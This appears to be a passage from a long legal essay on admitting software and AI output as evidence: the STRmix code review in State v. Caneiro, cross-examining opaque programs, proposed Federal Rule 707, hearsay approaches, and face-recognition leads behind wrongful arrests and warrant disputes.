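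The judge then heard twelve days of testimony and argument, and admitted the evidence in a 212-page ruling, *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (Lemieux, 2025). By then New Jersey had replaced the Frye test with one close to Daubert. The defence conceded that its experts had found no bugs in either version.

How much that concession proves depends on how hard they looked:

| Defence expert | What he did | What he concluded |
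|---|---|---|
| Nathan Adams | Read the older version for three days but could not build a working copy | The development did not follow the IEEE standard; he gave no specific example of unreliable code |
| Paul Martin | Looked across both versions and read some parts closely | The code was "quite good" and professional, though the older version lacked some tests |
| Mats Heimdahl | Reviewed the documents that state what the program should do | The program was not ready for use |

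Adams, who had also reviewed FST, needed a licence file but did not tell the court or STRmix's developers that he was stuck, and they learned of it from his report eight months later. Martin also ran into problems, asked for help and got it, but he told the court that he had not been looking for bugs because nobody had hired him to. These reviews are therefore weaker evidence about STRmix than a long search by someone who could run the program would have been. Lemieux could fairly answer that the defence had been free to arrange such a search. He also acknowledged that surviving a review does not prove a program reliable.

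Adams hinted at flaws he had seen in earlier reviews but said confidentiality agreements prevented him from describing them. Lemieux counted Adams's failure to reproduce the flaws against him. A judge can hardly give weight to an undisclosed flaw, but *Anderson* raised the same difficulty. If each protective order confines what an expert learns to one case, the next defendant has to pay for the same search again, and the next judge cannot tell whether the program has no flaws or the expert is barred from describing them. A protective order could instead let the expert report a suspected fault, under seal, to any court where the program is in use.

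#### How the known errors came to light

John Buckleton, the STRmix developer, testified that users, rather than code reviewers, had found every known coding error in the program. He described the errors as minor and publishes a list of them. Steven Myers, a criminalist at California's Department of Justice, found three by repeating STRmix's calculations for individual samples in Microsoft Excel. He could do this because STRmix can write out every step.

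This is the best evidence in the record that testing reveals more than reading the code. The comparison is uneven, though, because laboratories have run STRmix for years while Adams had three days. FST also shows that someone reading the code can find something users have missed. Myers also went beyond what most people mean by testing inputs and outputs, because he checked the steps in between, which is possible only if the program reveals them. A defendant who has the detailed output, the equations and a working copy of the program can check the arithmetic of his own case without seeing any code, and may learn more that way than from reading thousands of lines that never affected his sample.

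An international commission of forensic geneticists took roughly this position in 2016. It did not think reading code was useful for finding facts in a legal case, because thorough validation should reveal coding errors. But it recommended that developers provide the code if a court asked, with protection for their commercial interests. Michael Coble, who chaired the commission, was a witness for the state in *Caneiro*.

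### Independent software verification

Caneiro's lawyers could not point to a bug, but they argued that nobody could trust STRmix until independent engineers had put it through formal verification and validation. In software engineering, verification means checking that a program meets its written specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. Forensic laboratories use "validation" more narrowly, for tests on known samples, so the two sides in such hearings can easily misunderstand each other.

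The defence relied on IEEE 1012, a standard that grades systems by how much harm a failure could do. Adams put STRmix at level four, the highest, because a wrong result could cost somebody their liberty. For the most serious systems the standard calls for three kinds of independence:

- technical, so that people who did not write the code examine it;
- managerial, so that the examiners do not answer to the programmers' managers;
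- financial, so that the developer does not control the budget for testing.

Buckleton said that STRmix had all three. An outside firm, Orbit Systems, writes the code, a New Zealand government institute tests it, and the institute's scientists have salaries that do not depend on the results. Adams replied that the institute is itself a developer of STRmix, and rated its independence as the lowest on the scale. He seems to be right in the ordinary sense of "independence", because a government scientist with no financial stake in a test may still not want to find that a program he helped to create is wrong.

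Lemieux did not need to settle it, because he held that the standard is voluntary and that no rule requires independent verification. He gave two further reasons, one stronger than the other.

One of the judge's points was that a program can work well even if its developers did things in the wrong order. Heimdahl objected that STRmix's developers wrote its requirements document after the program, but that does not make the ratios it calculates wrong. Some of the defence's examples support the judge. Adams complained that a document said the number of contributors must not be zero, when it should have said that it must be a positive whole number. The program already accepted only positive whole numbers. Martin's point was more serious. The newer version checked that the results of calculations fit into the space the computer sets aside for them, and the older one did not. A number too big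 for its space can turn into a completely different number. Martin thought independent verification would have caught the omission, but nobody showed that it had ever affected a result.

Lemieux's other reason was that STRmix is not a safety-critical system like an autopilot or a reactor control. When one of those fails, people may die before anybody can intervene, whereas a DNA result has to pass through an expert, cross-examination and a jury before it harms a defendant. But those steps catch only errors that somebody in the courtroom can recognise. If a hidden fault turned a ratio of 50 into 50 million, the expert would report it in good faith, and the jury would have no reason to doubt it unless other evidence pointed the other way. The autopilot comparison is a better argument against demanding every document in the standard than against letting outsiders test the code.

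Lemieux followed *Pickett* in counting the opinions of computer scientists as well as those of forensic DNA analysts. Bove took a different view a year later. Lemieux's choice made little difference to the result, because he relied mainly on the version of the software standards that DNA scientists had adopted. Under those standards, developers should disclose the method, test and document each version, and publish their errors and fixes.

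Unlike Anderson, Caneiro went to trial. In February 2026, after a six-week trial, a jury took less than five hours to convict him on every count, including four of murder. Lemieux (2026), in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, refused him a new trial in April. His lawyers had complained about the judge's treatment of them, the prosecutor's closing speech, private written submissions to the judge and the evidence on the value of a theft. They had not complained about STRmix's code. In part of the closing speech, the prosecutor had responded to a defence DNA expert's point that relatives share many of the same alleles, which the jury could understand without the source code.

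## Outputs that nobody can explain or cross-examine

Reading STRmix's code was worthwhile because people wrote it to carry out equations that other people can follow. An expert who found a faulty line could say what it should have done. The gait program that identified Tom Harker has little code of that kind, and reading the numbers in its network would not show the defence why it identified him.

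### Secret programs and inexplicable ones

An output is inexplicable if nobody, including the people who built the system, can give reasons for it that a person could assess. A court can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, but that will not produce an explanation if none exists.

Keeping a program's code secret is a separate problem from being unable to explain its outputs. Most defendants have never seen TrueAllele's code, but its published equations explain what it does with a DNA mixture. Conversely, some AI developers let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers adjusted during training. People run these models without being able to say why one of them gave a particular answer.

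An expert can explain how the gait program's makers trained it, by showing it films of known walkers and adjusting its numbers when it gave a wrong name. She can also explain the arithmetic. But she cannot explain why this clip led to Harker and not to one of the other 399 employees. After an hour of clear testimony about training and arithmetic, jurors might well believe she had explained the match too.

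Disclosure is still useful. Harker's lawyer might learn that the program had 300 films of Harker and only five of most of his colleagues, or that he was the only employee filmed in a hood. The defence could then run the program on other people in hoods and see whether it identifies them as Harker too. It could also blank out parts of the film one at a time. If the program names someone else only when the left leg is blanked out, that part of the image affects the result, though the program may be responding to the trousers.

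When someone asks a chatbot to explain an answer, the reasons it gives are another output of the same network. They may be plausible but have little to do with the calculation that produced the answer.

### What cross-examination finds

Suppose the prosecution calls a human gait expert instead, and he says the man in the clip is Harker. Harker's lawyer can ask who is paying the expert, and whether he knew before watching the clip that the police suspected Harker. She can ask how often he has identified somebody in a hood at night, and whether he gave the police a different name at first. If he says he is certain, she can ask how he knows. None of these questions requires him to describe what went on in his brain when he recognised the walk.

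Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that some machine output, like testimony, depends on the credibility of its source and needs similar testing. The output can mislead because of the machine's design, because the analysis is unsound, or because people misread the output. For example, a juror who sees "match score 0.93" may take it for a 93% chance of guilt. Roth proposed safeguards including access before trial, courtroom tests, jury instructions and, for some evidence, required corroboration.

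Much of what a lawyer looks for in a human expert has a rough counterpart:

| What the lawyer looks for | What can serve for a program | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The instructions people gave it, and who chose its training data | Nobody may have kept them |
| Lack of relevant experience | Tests on cases with the same difficulty | The defence has to think of the difficulty first |
| Inconsistency | Earlier outputs, and new runs on altered input | The defence needs a working copy |
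| Selective reporting | A log of every run | The party offering the result may control the log |
| Overclaiming | Error rates from independent tests | The tests may not resemble the case |

Rerunning the program can reveal more than questioning a person. Suppose the defence films 50 volunteers walking in daylight and again at night in hoods. The program names 49 correctly in daylight but only 38 at night. A human expert might honestly say that hoods make little difference, and the defence would have trouble proving him wrong.

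Inconsistent outputs need more care. Suppose the defence cuts the clip in two, and the program returns Harker for the first six seconds and a colleague for the last five. The change may be a reason to doubt the identification, as it would be if a witness changed his story, or five seconds of film may just be too short. Testing the program on clips of known people, cut in the same way, would help show which. If it hardly ever changes its answer on those, the change in Harker's case is a reason for doubt.

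A log matters because the program keeps no record of earlier runs. If an investigator ran it on eight different crops of the film, got Harker's name once and printed only that result, the printout would look the same as if he had run it only once. A lawyer could at least ask a human expert whether the police had shown him other versions.

### An expert and his prompts

A Texas trial in 2026 showed how useful a record of the instructions given to an AI can be. Homeowners sued 3M over a 2020 explosion at Watson Grinding, a Houston factory, that killed three people and destroyed about 200 homes. They alleged that 3M had not properly serviced the factory's gas detection system. An expert witness for 3M used ChatGPT for significant parts of his report. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) quotes his prompts, which asked for an "exceptional" report that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault".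 The plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had produced more than 80% of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*.

The prompts told the chatbot to clear 3M, and it would probably have done so whether or not the company was at fault. The report's conclusion is therefore nearly worthless as evidence (in the terms used for DNA, its likelihood ratio is close to 1), although the prompts do not show that 3M was at fault.

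To show this, the plaintiffs needed the prompts, which Koebler points out the other side can obtain in litigation, and a witness who had to answer for them. Nobody had to understand ChatGPT's network. If nobody had kept the prompts, and 3M had been able to offer the same text through an employee who had merely printed it, the jury would have seen only a confidently worded analysis.

Even with good records, a lawyer who has no witness to question cannot follow up a surprising answer at once, in front of the jury. A witness who has sworn to tell the whole truth may also admit a weakness that nobody had suspected, whereas a program's output would not reveal that its makers did all their tests in summer. Substitutes for cross-examination also cost money and have to be ready before trial, which is hard on a defendant with a court-appointed lawyer. But cross-examination does not expose every kind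 of error either, since an honest eyewitness who is wrong may answer every question well. Roth argues in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* that machines have exposed a wider failing, which is that evidence law offers too few ways to challenge any source whose flaws questioning cannot reveal. She includes animals and absent human speakers among these sources.

### Whether a program can be a witness

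The Sixth Amendment gives a criminal defendant the right to be confronted with the witnesses against them. Since 2004 the Supreme Court has applied this right to "testimonial" statements, which are roughly those made for use as evidence. The prosecution generally cannot use such a statement unless the person who made it testifies, or is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to question that person. If a program's output counts as a statement by the program, the prosecution cannot satisfy this rule by calling the program as a witness.

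John Wakefield made an argument of this kind in New York after a jury convicted him of murder partly on the basis of a TrueAllele result. He said the software was the real witness, and he could not confront it without the source code. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court disagreed. It treated Perlin, TrueAllele's inventor, as the witness, and Wakefield's lawyer had been able to cross-examine him. The intermediate appeals court had been more cautious, accepting that people and software had produced the result together and leaving open whether an AI system might someday count as the maker of a statement.

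Treating Perlin as the witness works fairly well for TrueAllele because he can defend each of the model's assumptions. The defence could question an equivalent witness about the gait program's training and tests, but that witness could not explain why the program picked Harker, which is what the defence would most want to know.

The Supreme Court has since become stricter about human analysts. *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) concerned a forensic expert who testified about a drug test another analyst had done. As Furman summarises it, the Court held that an expert who discloses an absent analyst's testimonial statements to the jury violates the right to confrontation, even if the expert claims only to be explaining the basis for an opinion. Lower courts disagree about whether the expert may still rely on the absent analyst's report without disclosing it. Most have said no, and the Advisory Committee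 on Evidence Rules (2026), in the agenda for its May meeting, thought the Supreme Court had implied the same. That would conflict with Rule 703, which lets experts rely on inadmissible hearsay if others in their field reasonably would. The committee put off amending the rule because it expects the Supreme Court to settle the question fairly soon.

Together, *Wakefield* and *Smith* have an odd result. Suppose an analyst compares Harker's walk with the film, writes a report for the prosecution and then moves abroad. Under *Smith*, another expert cannot simply pass on her conclusion. If the laboratory replaces her with the gait program, the expert may be able to pass on its conclusion, because on the reasoning in *Wakefield* the program is not a witness. The constitutional protection would then cover the human part of the work but not the program's part, which is harder to question, and laboratories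 would have a small incentive to automate.

Judges sometimes answer that confronting a machine is impossible or impractical. Welton (2024) tries to rebut this by working out which rights would be most meaningful against particular machines. Roth would similarly count some machines as witnesses and interpret confrontation as a right to impeach them effectively. A defendant would then have a constitutional claim to some of the substitutes in the table, instead of depending on what a trial judge or software company will allow.

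### The rule drafted in 2025

The proposed federal Rule 707 is instead meant to keep unreliable output from reaching the jury. It would apply in both civil and criminal cases. It is aimed at parties who avoid Rule 702 by not calling an expert, for example by having a police officer report a facial recognition program's result.

The version of proposed Rule 707 published for comment in August 2025 covered machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness but that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it (National Law Review, *Decoding Proposed Rule 707*, 2025). A court could admit such evidence only if it met the requirements for expert testimony. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

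Furman counts 59 written comments submitted by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Many objected to the wording because "machine-generated" could cover an email or a fax, and nobody could be sure which instruments were simple.

A more serious objection was that the rule might encourage parties to offer AI output without an expert by setting out how to do it, the opposite of what its drafters intended. The Washington Legal Foundation, a public-interest law firm, made this argument in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026). Supporters pointed out that parties can already try this. According to its own presentation, the American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often works like expert testimony and parties should not be able to use it to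 get around the safeguards for experts.

Others thought Rule 702 was the wrong model. A comment in the January hearing packet of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) recommended standards written for machines, so that judges would not have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms. The reporter, Capra, replied that the same output would then be subject to one set of standards when an expert testified and another when none did. That is a strong reply because the rule is meant to close a loophole, and any difference between the two sets would create a new one.

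The Justice Department told the committee in May that it would prefer no Rule 707 at all, because the problem had not yet appeared in court and trial judges could already require an expert. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, answered that defenders were already seeing such evidence, and gave phone data as an example. A copy of everything on a phone may need no expert, but if investigators feed it to an AI tool that infers who is connected to whom, that inference is the kind of analysis an expert would do. Roth added that a judge can currently admit such analysis through a lay witness without applying Rule 702. Her point holds even if the Justice Department is right that few parties have tried it.

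### What the May 2026 redraft concedes

Capra brought the committee three new versions of Rule 707 in May. One would require an expert to establish reliability before trial. Another would also require an expert at trial, which would make Rule 707 nearly the same as Rule 702. The members preferred a compromise. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but "in exceptional circumstances" the court could rely on other proof. The redraft also replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", drops the exception for simple instruments and requires the party to give notice. It exempts facts that a court can accept without proof, such as a distance from Google Maps.

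In the committee note that goes with the redraft, the drafters list what a judge should normally consider. Applied to Harker, their list comes to this:

- Do the program's data represent people like the warehouse staff?
- Have its makers tested it in conditions similar enough to a wet road at night?
- What records does it keep, and can somebody else reproduce the result?
- Has anybody independent of the makers evaluated it, and can the defence get access to it?
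- Has the defence received enough information about how and why it works?

The gait program could do well on the first four of these and badly on the last. The drafters would usually exclude such a program, unless expert testimony about its training and proof of a low error rate make up for the missing explanation.

Harker's prosecutor would then not have to give any reason for this particular identification, so long as the method had proved accurate on others. On paper, some human experts face a stricter test. The drafters quote a committee note from 2000, under which a witness who relies mainly on experience must explain how that experience leads to the conclusion. A gait expert who testified "I can't tell you why, but I'm right 99 times in 100" would seem to fail that test, even though a program's identification could be admitted on the same record.

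The concession has limits, though. According to the note, validation studies may make it unnecessary to call an expert. They can also help make up for the lack of an explanation, but in that case the drafters also want an expert who can describe the training. So a track record can apparently replace the expert or the explanation, but the note doesn't clearly support replacing both. A prosecutor who sent the judge a validation report, with nobody to answer questions about it and no account of how the program chose Harker, would be asking for more than the drafters offered.

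Even if the expert on training cannot explain the result, she can help the judge, mostly in deciding whether the track record applies. She would know, for example, whether the makers had tested the program on the same films they trained it on, in which case the 99% figure would mean very little. The law also still requires reliable application to the facts of the case.

The drafters give no figure for a low rate of error. This is sensible for a general rule, since 1% might be fine in a dispute over a damaged parcel and alarming in a murder trial, but it leaves trial judges to disagree about what counts as low. The note also attributes inexplicability to a machine that "has developed the ability to program itself". The gait program never did that. Its makers adjusted its numbers by a procedure they chose, yet nobody can explain its results. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the passage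 does not apply to it, which the committee can hardly want.

The drafters acknowledge that a jury may find AI output harder to judge than the testimony of an expert who faces cross-examination. They suggest that the other side could call its own expert or point to inconsistent outputs, much as Rule 806 lets a lawyer attack the credibility of an absent person whose statement the jury has heard. They also suggest that judges consider telling jurors that machines make mistakes. That instruction alone would do little for Harker, because it would not help jurors tell whether the machine made a mistake in his case.

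### Where the project stood in November 2026

The committee arranged to hear from AI specialists and trial lawyers about the redraft at its fall meeting, scheduled for 15 October in Boston (official notice reposted by Govly, 2026). *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from the advocacy group LCJ, describes the purpose as deciding whether courts need the AI rules and, if so, how to make them workable.

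Rule 707 shared the agenda with a draft rule on deepfakes, where the question is whether a recording is genuine. Harker's film is genuine, and only the program's reading of it is in doubt. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported the day after the meeting that OpenAI and Meta had warned that deepfakes could cause difficulty for courts. But only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had faced a deepfake challenge, which supports those who want to wait.

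By early November, Law360 was reporting that the project was stuck on the burden for litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the definition of AI, and that officials were moving towards shelving it. The redraft's definition, borrowed from a 2020 statute, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. This is a real difficulty because the definition does not depend on whether anybody can explain the system, so it could easily include a program with published equations. Ontario is going ahead with its own rules for civil cases. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the province's rules committee expected to have a text in November.

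### Treating the output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin proposes extending the hearsay rule to AI. Under his proposal, a police officer generally could not repeat in court ChatGPT's conclusion that Harker lit the fire, just as the officer generally could not repeat a neighbour's. This would not exclude all AI statements, because the hearsay rules also have a framework for deciding which ones to admit, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog.

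The committee had rejected this approach, reasoning that the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This is true but not decisive, because the hearsay rule also applies when the speaker is dead, and courts then ask whether an exception fits. Some exceptions depend on circumstances that make a statement trustworthy, and a party could presumably use a program's track record to argue that its output is trustworthy too. Judges might then ask much the same questions as under Rule 707.

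Bellin's proposal would mainly change the default, excluding the officer's account of what ChatGPT concluded unless the prosecutor finds an exception or calls an expert who can defend the tool. Lawyers and judges know the hearsay rules well and apply them quickly, often in the middle of a trial. But the rules developed for human speakers. One exception admits an excited remark because the speaker had no time to invent a lie, which makes no sense for a program, and courts would have to decide which other exceptions do make sense.

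### Human experts who cannot explain themselves

Some people object that all this holds machines to a standard that human experts do not meet. A fingerprint examiner can point to ridges that look alike in two prints, but her judgement that they are alike enough to come from one finger rests on years of practice that she cannot put into words. Courts have admitted such testimony for over a century, and people still argue about it. New Jersey's Supreme Court was deciding a fingerprint case, *State v. Lee*, in June 2026.

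The usual reply is that the examiner can at least be questioned, which is a good reply if the lawyer asks the right questions. Asked why the prints match, the examiner will give reasons that she may sincerely believe but may have put together after making the judgement, much as a chatbot might when asked to explain itself. It is more useful to ask about her work, such as whether she knew that the police had a suspect, whether a second examiner disagreed, and whether she has ever made a false match. She can answer these questions truthfully without understanding her own perception, and other people can often check the answers.

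Records and tests can show how reliable a program is, sometimes better than they can for a human fingerprint examiner. Researchers measure examiners' accuracy by giving them prints from known fingers and counting the mistakes, and they can test a program the same way. But an examiner may take more care when she knows it is a test, and she can look at only so many prints in a day. A program can process a million, and if nobody changes it, it will not tire or take more care during a test.

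So the objection succeeds against a rule that would exclude machine output merely because nobody can explain it, but it does not justify admitting that output on the same terms as a human opinion. A human examiner has to appear in court, take an oath and answer the other side's questions. The court can scrutinise a program in a comparable way only if somebody kept the logs, tested it and gave the defence a copy to run. A program's errors can also spread further. An examiner who misreads smudged prints affects her own cases, while a network that confuses two common gaits will do so in every police force that bought it, and a second force that checks the result with the same program will probably get the same wrong name.

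## Using an inadmissible conclusion to find admissible evidence

Suppose the trial judge rules that the jury may not hear the gait program's identification of Tom Harker. The investigators can still act on it by asking nearby shops for their sales records. One record shows that someone used Harker's bank card to buy a petrol can and ten litres of petrol on the afternoon before the fire. The shop's manager can testify to the sale and the defence can question her about it, so nobody has to defend the program in front of the jury.

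An investigative lead is a conclusion that investigators use only to decide where to look for other evidence. Police have long treated anonymous tips this way. A lead is acceptable even if its source is too weak or too opaque for a trial, because whatever the police find by following it goes through the ordinary checks. If the lead is wrong, they may lose only a few hours. Draft Rule 707 would not affect leads, since it covers only what a party offers in evidence.

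Police need no particular level of proof to read records that a shop gives them voluntarily. To arrest Harker or search his home, they need probable cause, which for a search means a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime there. The first judge to assess a lead is therefore often the one who decides whether to issue a warrant, and that judge can consider material that a jury would not be allowed to hear. How the police got the lead also matters. If they had secretly recorded Harker with his lawyer, an American court might exclude the sales record too, because courts often bar evidence that police find by violating someone's rights.

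Using a lead like this works only if the later evidence is independent of it, meaning that the evidence would probably have come out differently if the lead were wrong. If the program had confused Harker with a colleague, Harker's bank card would probably show no petrol purchase. But a detective who already knows the program's answer adds very little by agreeing that the walk looks like Harker's. The police must also disclose the lead. Otherwise the defence cannot tell whether the later evidence was independent or whom else the lead pointed to.

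### Searching ten million faces

Police use face recognition programs mostly to generate leads. An officer submits a picture (the probe image) of an unknown person. The program converts the face into a set of numbers, compares it with the faces in a database and returns a list of candidates, usually with the most similar first.

Suppose the database holds ten million photographs, one per person, and the program wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. That is a far lower error rate than the gait program's, but a single search makes ten million comparisons:

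10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 innocent candidates

If the culprit is in the database and the program finds him, the list has about eleven names, and each has about a 9% chance of being his. If there is only a 50% chance that he is in the database, each name's chance falls to about 5%. The search is still very useful because it narrows ten million people to about eleven. But an officer who arrests one of them based on the match alone will probably arrest an innocent person.

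The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) quotes a former Detroit police chief, who said that facial recognition used by itself would misidentify people 96% of the time. The figure was a remark rather than a test result, but the example shows how it could be true of a program that makes very few errors per comparison. Larger databases make the problem worse. Clearview AI searches more than 70 billion images, so an error rate of one in a million would give more than 70,000 false matches.

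A real search normally returns a much shorter list, because the operator sets a similarity threshold or asks for a fixed number of candidates. The culprit may still not be on it. According to a biometrics expert's brief summarised in *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026), police may set the threshold low to make sure the list is full. The program then returns its ten best candidates even if none of them is a good match.

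### Why a line-up adds little

After a facial recognition program suggests a candidate, investigators can put his photograph in a line-up and show it to an eyewitness. If she picks him, her choice does not independently confirm the match. The program chose him because he looks like the person in the picture, so even if he is innocent, he is likely to look like the culprit to her too.

Suppose a witness picks the culprit 60% of the time when his photograph is in the line-up. If police suspected an innocent man for some other reason, such as a grudge, she might pick him 5% of the time. Her choice then has a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 5, or 12. If the innocent man is a lookalike from a face search, she might pick him 40% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.5. By Bayes' rule, the evidence changes a candidate's 9% chance of being the culprit as follows:

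| Further evidence against the candidate | Likelihood ratio | Chance that he is the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9% |
| A witness picks him, and he is a lookalike | 1.5 | 13% |
| A witness picks him, if he were no more like the culprit than any other suspect | 12 | 55% |
| Phone records place him at the scene, as they would 1 innocent candidate in 1,000 | 1,000 | 99% |

The figures are invented, but the order of the rows should hold for most real searches. The phone records add so much because looking like the culprit does not make a person's phone any more likely to have been near the scene. A witness can also add more if she remembers something the camera missed, such as a voice or a tattoo. Police can make the line-up fairer by filling it with people who resemble the probe image as closely as the suspect does. A witness who goes by general resemblance will then often pick someone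 other than the suspect.

Officers who pick one face from the candidate list have the same difficulty. The ACLU cites research in which human operators were wrong about half the time when deciding which candidates matched the probe image. Officers may also defer to the program's ranking, or assume that the right person must be on the list.

A Minnesota burglary case shows how a prosecution can continue on other evidence. In 2020 an analyst used a program to search for a man filmed taking a television out of a clinic. She got 20 booking photographs, ruled some out by eye and offered Gerald Archambault as a possible match. She did not keep the search results. In 2024 Judge Andrew Gordon excluded the match because neither the program nor the analyst's use of it was reliable enough. He let the prosecution continue because an independent tip had also named Archambault.

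### Arrests that followed a match

In its April 2026 brief, the ACLU counted at least 14 known wrongful arrests in the United States that involved police reliance on a false face match. This count does not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches police have run or how many mistaken arrests never became public.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. After a face search produced his old driving-licence photograph, a security contractor picked him out of a photo line-up. She had seen the theft only on the shop's video, so she was repeating the comparison the program had already made. In 2023 the same department arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a face search led to her photograph and the victim himself picked it. In a brief for her lawsuit, the ACLU (2024) argued that an identification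 based solely on a search result is inherently suggestive.

In other cases, police apparently had evidence against the match and did not give it enough weight:

- Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, spent nearly six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Agraz (2026), in *Tennessee Grandmother Jailed Nearly Six Months After AI Facial Recognition Match*, reports her claim that police pursued her despite evidence that she was in Tennessee at the time.
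- Florida police arrested Robert Dillon for allegedly trying to lure a child at a restaurant five hours from his home. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the warrant application left out his denial, the poor quality of the probe image and a licence-plate search that had not found his vehicles in the county around that time.
- A police officer in Reno, Nevada, testified in January 2026 that he should never have arrested a man named Killinger. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, he accepted that a match needed corroboration and that he had none.

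Lipps's and Dillon's accounts come from lawsuits that no court has yet decided. If the accounts are right, the police needed to treat evidence that their suspect was elsewhere as a reason to doubt the match, and they didn't need better software to do that.

Williams settled with Detroit in June 2024. The city paid him $300,000 and agreed to rules that a court can enforce for four years:

- Police may not arrest anybody solely on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up.
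- Before they put a matched person in a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime.
- Officers must have training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department must audit the cases since 2017 in which it used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.

The second of these rules is the most useful because it requires police to find the independent evidence before a witness can mistakenly identify a lookalike.

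Other departments tell officers to treat matches only as leads, but such a policy does little if nobody enforces it. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested and jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. He alleges in his complaint that the police department's own policy did not let officers establish identity from a match. In November 2026 a federal judge allowed him to sue the detective, ruling that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI," as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. The judge also denied the detective immunity at this stage. The risk of paying damages gives officers a stronger reason to look for corroboration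 than a policy alone does.

### What the defence may see

Prosecutors often argue that the defence has no need to examine a match that they do not offer as evidence. They add that police follow up many tips and hunches without telling the defendant about each one, and that the defence can challenge everything the jury hears at trial. Defence lawyers reply that they cannot simply assume the later evidence is independent of the match, and that the list of possible matches may include the real culprit.

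New Jersey's courts have considered this twice. After a robbery at a phone shop in 2019, police used face recognition to find a picture of Francisco Arteaga, then used it to identify and charge him. He said he had never been to New Jersey. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), the state's appeals court ruled, in an opinion by Judge Mawla, that he was entitled to the information he had asked for. His 13 requests included the source code, error rates, the probe image with any edits, the full candidate list and the analyst's qualifications. Arteaga later pleaded guilty, so no jury heard what the material might have revealed. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024) is so titled because the ruling changed little.

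The second case went to the state's Supreme Court. Police investigating a fatal shooting in Jersey City showed street video to an informant, who knew one man as "Fat Daddy" and gave them his Instagram name. They ran a face search on the profile photograph and got a booking photograph of Tybear Miles. His sister and his former girlfriend then recognised him in stills from earlier that evening. Prosecutors argued in the State of New Jersey's *Appellant's brief in support of motion* that the informant's tip would have led police to these witnesses anyway, and that none of the later witnesses had seen a photograph from the face search.

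Their argument about independence had some merit. A sister knows her brother's face far better than a stranger knows a robber's. If the search had produced the wrong man, police would have questioned that man's sister, and she would probably have said the man in the stills wasn't her brother. But the stills only placed Miles near the scene, and no witness identified him as the shooter. In one of the two searches, seven photographs ranked above his.

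In June 2026 the court unanimously ordered the prosecution to disclose which tools it had used and how. Fasciale said Miles might need this information to challenge the witnesses' identifications and the investigation, and to show that somebody else might be guilty. The court expected defendants to need such basic information in most cases. It refused to make disclosure of the source code automatic, and instead applied the *Pickett* test of particularized need. Miles's lawyer had said he did not know how helpful the code would be.

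This level of disclosure seems about right for a lead. A hidden fault in the code can mislead the jury directly if the program's output is itself evidence. But when the output is only a lead, the defence usually has more use for the candidate list and the probe image than for the code, and the prosecution can provide both easily. Even New Jersey's Attorney General accepted that disclosing them was prudent.

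### The Cleveland warrant

In February 2024 a street camera in Cleveland filmed a man fatally shooting Blake Story. The footage was too poor to identify the gunman. Six days later, detectives watching a live camera saw a man with similar clothes, build, hair and walk leave the area of an apartment building near the scene and go to a shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to a regional intelligence centre, which ran them through Clearview. According to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025), the search returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert. In its email, the centre called him a "likely match."

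The search could at most identify the man in the shop. The belief that he was also the gunman depended on the detectives' own comparison of the two videos.

The detective who applied for a warrant to search Tolbert's apartment wrote that police had "received an identification" from the centre. He did not mention face recognition, the other candidates, or the report's disclaimer that results were only leads and that investigators must verify them independently. The gunman had worn dark Adidas clothing, and police found a black Adidas tracksuit and a 9 mm pistol in the apartment.

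In January 2025 the trial judge excluded everything from the search, comparing the centre's information to a tip from an anonymous informant. Prosecutors said the ruling had destroyed any reasonable possibility of effectively prosecuting the charge, The Record reported. In September 2025 an appeals court reversed the decision because the trial judge had not made the necessary findings. Calabrese (2025) explained in *State v. Tolbert* that the trial judge first had to decide whether the detective had made a false statement knowingly or recklessly. If so, the judge had to remove the statement and decide whether the rest of the application still showed probable cause. The judge also had to consider whether the detective had presented a significant inference of his own as fact. The trial judge excluded the evidence again, and the State's second appeal was pending in April 2026, when the ACLU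 and other groups filed their brief supporting Tolbert.

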